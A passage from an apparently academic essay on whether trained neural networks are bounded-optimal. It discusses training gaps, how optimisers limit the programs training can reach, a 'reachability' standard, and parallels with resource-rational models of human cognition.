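A developer can often demonstrate a training gap by training for longer. If this lowers the loss on fresh text by 0.01 without changing the architecture, the released weights had a gap of at least 0.01. Pruning can also demonstrate a gap if it lowers the loss and the original architecture can run the pruned program. A model with a redesigned output head, a proposed fix for the disputed gradient bottleneck, can't show whether the original model had a gap, because its architecture is different.

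Outsiders can run the same test on a model with downloadable weights. For a closed model, they usually can't confirm that two versions have the same architecture. Li's factual questions give an estimate of a model's size, but the 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. A higher score for a new version alone therefore doesn't prove that the old one had a training gap.

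No comparable test shows that a deployed model is close to bounded-optimal. For logarithmic loss, the training gap can't exceed the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.76 has a gap between 0 and 0.76. Lowering that upper limit requires a proof that no program the architecture can run gets below some positive loss. Nobody has such a proof for real text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor on loss among the problems that Pachocki acknowledges. A developer can report that several optimisers and teachers produced nothing better, but that doesn't lower the upper limit on the gap.

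The claim must also specify the machine and the performance measure. If a developer rounds the weights to fewer bits for deployment, the comparison must use weights rounded the same way. The published losses were measured on base models before reinforcement learning, so they don't describe the weights that customers use. A large gap in text prediction may also matter little in practice. For example, Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite logarithmic loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Claims about how well a deployed model writes software or answers medical questions require comparisons on those tasks.

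## Deciding whether training counts as part of the machine

The smallest Game of Life network can compute the rule exactly, but 61 of Springer and Kenyon's 64 training runs ended at weights that don't. There are three ways to describe those 61 networks:

- On the *architecture view*, the machine is the architecture alone. The failed networks have a training gap, and the tester reports its size.
- On the *reachability view*, the optimiser, the data and the training budget also count as limits of the machine. A network is optimal if it is the best that this training could produce.
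- On the *dynamics view*, optimality is the wrong idea. What explains a network is the path that training took from its starting weights.

Russell and Subramanian's 1995 definition gives the architecture view. They describe the learning algorithm in their theorem as "external to the agent" and leave open how bounded optimality applies to agents that learn while they act. They suggest that if such an agent's program is too small, it may have no stable best configuration and would have to keep rewriting itself.

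We can fit a learning agent into the definition by treating the learning rule as part of the machine and the starting weights as the program. The best program is then the set of starting weights from which the agent does best over its whole life. The specially built starting weights in Abbe and Sandon's universality theorem would be a program in this sense. But most networks finish training before anyone uses them, so the definition doesn't require us to count training as part of the machine.

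### How the optimiser limits what a network learns

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimiser is one of the limits on what a network can learn. On a neural network's loss, different optimisers can take different paths early in training and end at different minima. Researchers, they say, have come to think of training as if the loss were convex, in which case different optimisers can reach the same minimum and only their speed matters. For neural networks, the training procedure determines which of the functions an architecture can represent are reachable. The optimiser therefore changes the network's "effective expressivity", and comparing architectures only by what they can represent may be misleading.

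Pascanu and colleagues give the example of the recurrent network, which could run any computer program if it had unlimited memory. To learn a connection between distant steps, the network needs a gradient that may shrink at every step. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 1/38,000 of it remains after 100 steps. The recurrent networks that gradient descent can reach might therefore be much less capable than the architecture allows. The researchers raise this as a possibility without proving it, and no finite machine can run every program, however it is trained.

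They also argue that the benefits of size depend on the optimiser. A larger network has more minima near its starting point, so gradient descent tends to find one with small weights, but a method that took huge steps wouldn't. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that extra width helped gradient descent but not guess-and-check.

Their experiments concern *preconditioning*, which multiplies the gradient by a table P before each step:

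w ← w − ηP∇L(w)

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such table. Adam's table has entries only on the diagonal, so each weight gets its own step size. Shampoo, another optimiser, also uses entries off the diagonal, which account for how a change in one weight affects the slope for another.

Suppose a network outputs w₁ + w₂, the right answer is 1, and both weights start at 0. An optimiser that corrects each weight separately may raise both by 1, which makes the output 2, as wrong as before. An optimiser that accounts for both weights together raises each by 1/2, which gives the right answer. Pascanu and colleagues think that this kind of overshooting spreads a network's internal representation over more dimensions than the task needs, so that later learning interferes with it more.

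One experiment compared three optimizers, SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, by training networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one after another. Each version rearranged the pixels in a different fixed way. Each optimizer was tuned separately, and all three started from the same weights in each of ten repetitions. At the end, the Shampoo networks had the highest average accuracy over the three versions. Among the networks with 100 hidden units, those trained with Shampoo also had representations that used fewer dimensions.

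In another test, a network trained on only the digits 0 and 1 for one pass through the data, then on only 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it lost much of its accuracy on the earlier pairs but kept some.

Pascanu and colleagues call these examples closer to thought experiments, and they measured forgetting rather than distance from the best program. Even so, the results imply a training gap. If the stated distribution is an equal mix of the three MNIST versions, Shampoo's advantage is a lower bound on the other networks' training gap. Much of that gap probably comes from the order of the data, since training on a shuffled mix should prevent most of the forgetting.

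The experiments don't show that AdamW can't reach the programs Shampoo found. They compare averages over ten starts, so one AdamW run in fifty might still end at such a program. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that SGD and a version of L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from past gradients, end at clearly separate sets of weights. But the separation was clearest when L-BFGS overfitted, so it may partly reflect how closely each method fitted the training data.

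### An optimiser that can't reach the best program

Powerpropagation is a stricter case. It stores each weight θ as φ|φ|^(α−1), with α above 1, and trains φ. When φ is small, so is its gradient, so weights near zero hardly move and training relies on the large ones. Many weights end up near zero, and removing them reduces accuracy only slightly. Pascanu and colleagues point out that an optimiser can have the same effect without changing how the network stores its weights, if the matrix P that multiplies the gradient has |θ|^β on its diagonal. For gradient flow, the two methods are equivalent when β = 2 − 2/α, apart from a constant factor in speed.

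With α = 2 and β = 1, this can prevent training from reaching the best program. Suppose a network computes wx, the right answer is x, and x² averages 1. Half the mean squared error is then (w − 1)²/2, so the best program has w = 1. Ordinary gradient flow takes w to 1 from every start. With the preconditioner, w changes at the rate |w|(1 − w). If w starts at −0.5, it rises towards 0 but never crosses it, so the loss never falls below 1/2. The architecture and its best program are the same for both optimisers, but only ordinary gradient flow can reach that program from a negative start.

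On the architecture view, Powerpropagation is a change in training, although it looks like a change of architecture and so makes the line between architecture and optimiser seem arbitrary. It writes each weight as φ|φ| and trains φ. Since φ|φ| can take every real value, the network can compute exactly the same functions as before, apart from rounding. An extra layer changes the machine if it lets the network compute functions it couldn't compute before.

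Pascanu and colleagues raise a related objection to their own position, which is that if rewriting the weights can do whatever an optimiser does, designers could put the preference into the model instead. They reply that the optimiser is sometimes easier to change and that, for a large pretrained model, it may be the only thing left to change. They also respond to the objection that designers shouldn't build in preferences by hand. They argue that every training method already has preferences, so it is better to understand them and choose them deliberately.

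This does not imply that training finds the best reachable program. Pascanu and colleagues are interested in optimisers that favour sparse or reusable solutions, even if they slow training, and note that reusable structure may reduce performance somewhat. Do and colleagues describe a similar result in the terms of the architecture view, attributing Muon's lower loss to the minima it can reach rather than to a change in the model's capacity.

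### The best reachable program

The reachability view needs a definition as exact as the one it replaces. Let T be the training procedure: the optimiser and its settings, the data, the budget and the distribution of random starting weights. The reachable set R_p(M, T) then holds the programs that T returns on architecture M with probability at least p, and the new standard is

w_reach = the program w in R_p(M, T) with the lowest L(w)

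Taken literally, this fails for large networks, because two runs almost never end at exactly the same weights, and R_p may be empty. Grouping programs by loss solves the problem. L_reach is then the lowest loss ℓ for which

P(L_run ≤ ℓ) ≥ p

With p at 1%, one run in a hundred does at least this well.

The choice of p can change whether a network counts as optimal. Suppose the smallest Game of Life network has a true success rate of 4.7% across runs. If p is 1%, L_reach is practically zero and the failed networks fall short of optimal. If p is 10%, the perfect program is too rare to count, so the best of the failed networks are optimal and the successful ones score better than optimal.

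### Whether every network becomes optimal

If the training setup T includes everything about a run, down to the random seed and the order of the examples, it can return only one program, which is then the best reachable program however badly it performs. A parity network that does no better than guessing would be optimal given its training history, just as an adder with every weight fixed in advance is bounded-optimal.

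Specifying the reachable set before looking at the result avoids this. Stating M, T, p and the data distribution in advance, and leaving the seed random, makes the claim testable. Suppose someone claims that a network is the best that 10,000 steps of Adam can reach, with p at 1%. If 5 of 100 fresh runs do better, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because that would happen only about 3 times in 1,000 if the true rate were 1%. The fresh runs must not include the network under test.

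In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) give a similar answer for theories of human behaviour. The theorist chooses the program with the highest utility, without using the behaviour to be explained. So the prediction can be wrong even if the person adapted to the same task the theorist observes them doing.

People often discover what limits training only by examining failures, so it is hard to specify every constraint in advance. In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a test for constraints that researchers add afterwards: they should improve predictions about more than the discrepancy that suggested them. The weak gradient for parity passes this test because it explains why training on final answers fails and also predicts that correct intermediate results should help, as they did in Kim and Suzuki's experiment.

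### Where to stop adding constraints

If the optimiser counts as a limit, then perhaps whatever led engineers to choose it does too. They had limited time to tune the learning rate, limited knowledge of other methods, and a budget set by someone with constraints of their own. Similar regresses arise in metalevel rationality and in psychology. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, concede that even a mind that uses its resources well may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics".

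But the regress is a more serious problem for metalevel rationality than it is here. A metalevel-rational agent had to choose its computations during the time it had to act, and the definition did not count the time this took. A network's training is over before it answers, so it takes no time away from answering. Lewis and colleagues distinguish the computation needed to find a program from the computation needed to execute it, and their framework counts only the latter against the agent.

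What remains is a choice of where to stop. Let L_team be the lowest L_reach among all the procedures that a team can afford. Then

L_BO ≤ L_team ≤ L_reach

A team considering another run of the same procedure should compare its network with L_reach, or with L_team if it is considering a different optimiser, though L_team is usually unknown. L_reach, L_team and L_BO can each serve as a standard, as long as whoever uses one says which it is. L_BO has the advantage of not changing when someone invents a better optimiser.

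### A run doesn't choose the best outcome

Even with everything specified in advance, a training run returns a random draw from the programs that T can produce, without comparing it with the others. We therefore can't explain a run's result by saying it is the best reachable program, unless nearly all runs do about equally well. In the Game of Life, with p at 1%, the best reachable program is perfect, but the typical run fails. Training also uses the loss on its sample, while L_reach ranks programs by population loss.

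One reply is to add the missing selection by training k networks and keeping the one that does best on fresh data. The chance that at least one network is among the top 5% of outcomes is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 64% for 20 runs and 95% for 59. Training 59 networks and keeping the best is a new procedure, and its result is usually close to the best that a single run could reach. Few developers could train their largest language model 59 times, so for those models the reply works only if separate runs end at about the same loss.

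This objection is harder to answer than the charge of triviality, because a network drawn at random hasn't been selected as the best, however carefully the terms are defined. A developer can still use the reachability view to estimate how good a result to expect from a training recipe, but can't assume that a particular network is the best result.

### The same assumption about people

Psychologists who use bounded optimality face a similar problem, with evolution, culture and learning in place of gradient descent. In the framework of Lewis and colleagues, a theorist specifies the mind's processing limits, an environment and a utility function, derives the best program, and compares it with what people do. The optimisation stands in for the processes that adapted people to their environment.

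In one example, people responded to a tone by voice and to a pattern by hand. They earned points for speed and lost points for responding in the wrong order. Researchers had taken the usual results in such tasks as a sign that the mind can select only one response at a time. But the best programs for machines with and without that limit produced broadly the same results, so the results alone didn't show that the mind has the limit. The analysis assumed that people had adapted to the task over thousands of trials with explicit feedback.

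A second example depends more on the assumed environment. Four cards show A, K, 7 and 2, and people must say which to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 7 on the other side. The right answer is A and 2, but in one study only 4% chose it, while 46% chose A and 7. Lewis and colleagues rework an analysis by Oaksford and Chater, who assumed that people want to gain information and that the properties in such rules are usually rare. Under these assumptions, the popular choice scores 36 and the correct one 30. If the properties are common, the correct choice scores 86 and the popular one 46. So the mistake may come from a program that is good for a different environment, much like the graph network's failure on chains.

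Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic as the one with the highest expected utility after accounting for the time and mental effort it takes. They believe evolution, development and lifelong learning have already solved the problem of finding it for most decisions. They then relax the standard in a way that resembles the reachability view, replacing the true environment with the limited information that experience and evolution have provided. Because adaptation is limited, they don't expect people to meet even the relaxed standard perfectly, and they say it is too early to know how close people come.

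In *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing*, Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) describe the optimality assumption as "maintained (but not tested)". When people fall short of the predicted optimum, the theorist revises the assumed limits. For example, Holmes and Cohen found that people in simple two-choice tasks earned rewards more slowly than the best program would, and then added errors in judging time and the mental effort of fine adjustments to the assumed limits. Trimmer and Houston go further and count natural selection as a constraint, since some learning rules may be easier to evolve than others.

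Howes and colleagues also summarise the critics. Bowers and Davis object that the evidence is thin, that theorists choose prior beliefs and utility functions arbitrarily, and that they neglect evolutionary and biological constraints. Gigerenzer and Todd doubt that optimisation under constraints avoids the intractability of ordinary optimisation. Simon held that studying an adaptive system means investigating empirically what keeps it from the optimum. He comes close to the dynamics view in a passage that Fleig-Goldstein quotes, where he writes that "our interest is in the learning process itself", meaning the process people actually use rather than an optimal one.

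Fleig-Goldstein answers that an optimal model is useful even when people depart from it, because the departures are evidence. Astronomers found Neptune by assuming Newton's law and studying where Uranus deviated from its predicted orbit. In a simulation of how people sort objects into categories, Icard found that tracking ten possible groupings worked better than tracking one, although tracking one fits human behaviour best. Tracking one is better than tracking two if the effort of tracking the second lowers the payoff by more than 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. Whether thinking lowers the payoff in this way is then a question for further research.

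This strategy doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. Assuming that people are optimal helps researchers infer the unknown machine, but engineers already know a network's architecture exactly and are testing whether the network is optimal. If they respond to every shortfall by adding a constraint, they can no longer find a training gap.

### What each view can explain

| View | A claim it can support | Evidence the claim needs |
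|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The network makes this error because no program on its architecture does better | The best program, or a lower bound on its loss |
| Reachability | People who follow this recipe will rarely get a better network | Many independent runs of the recipe |
| Dynamics | Training stalled because the gradient was too weak | Measurements during training, and a run in which removing the cause helps |

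The architecture view explains the errors of the linear attention layer, because even the best program that layer can run has a loss of 1.15. It doesn't explain why the failed Game of Life networks fall short of the best program their architecture can run, only that they do.

The dynamics view can explain cases in which the outcome changes but the best program doesn't. For example, the lower of Gibson and colleagues' two thresholds for Markov chains moved when they slowed the learning of the general method but kept the architecture the same.

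The dynamics view alone, though, provides no standard for judging whether a training run has failed. It describes training that ends in a useless parity network in the same terms as training that ends in a perfect one. Calling the useless network a shortfall requires a better program to compare it with, and the architecture determines which programs are possible.
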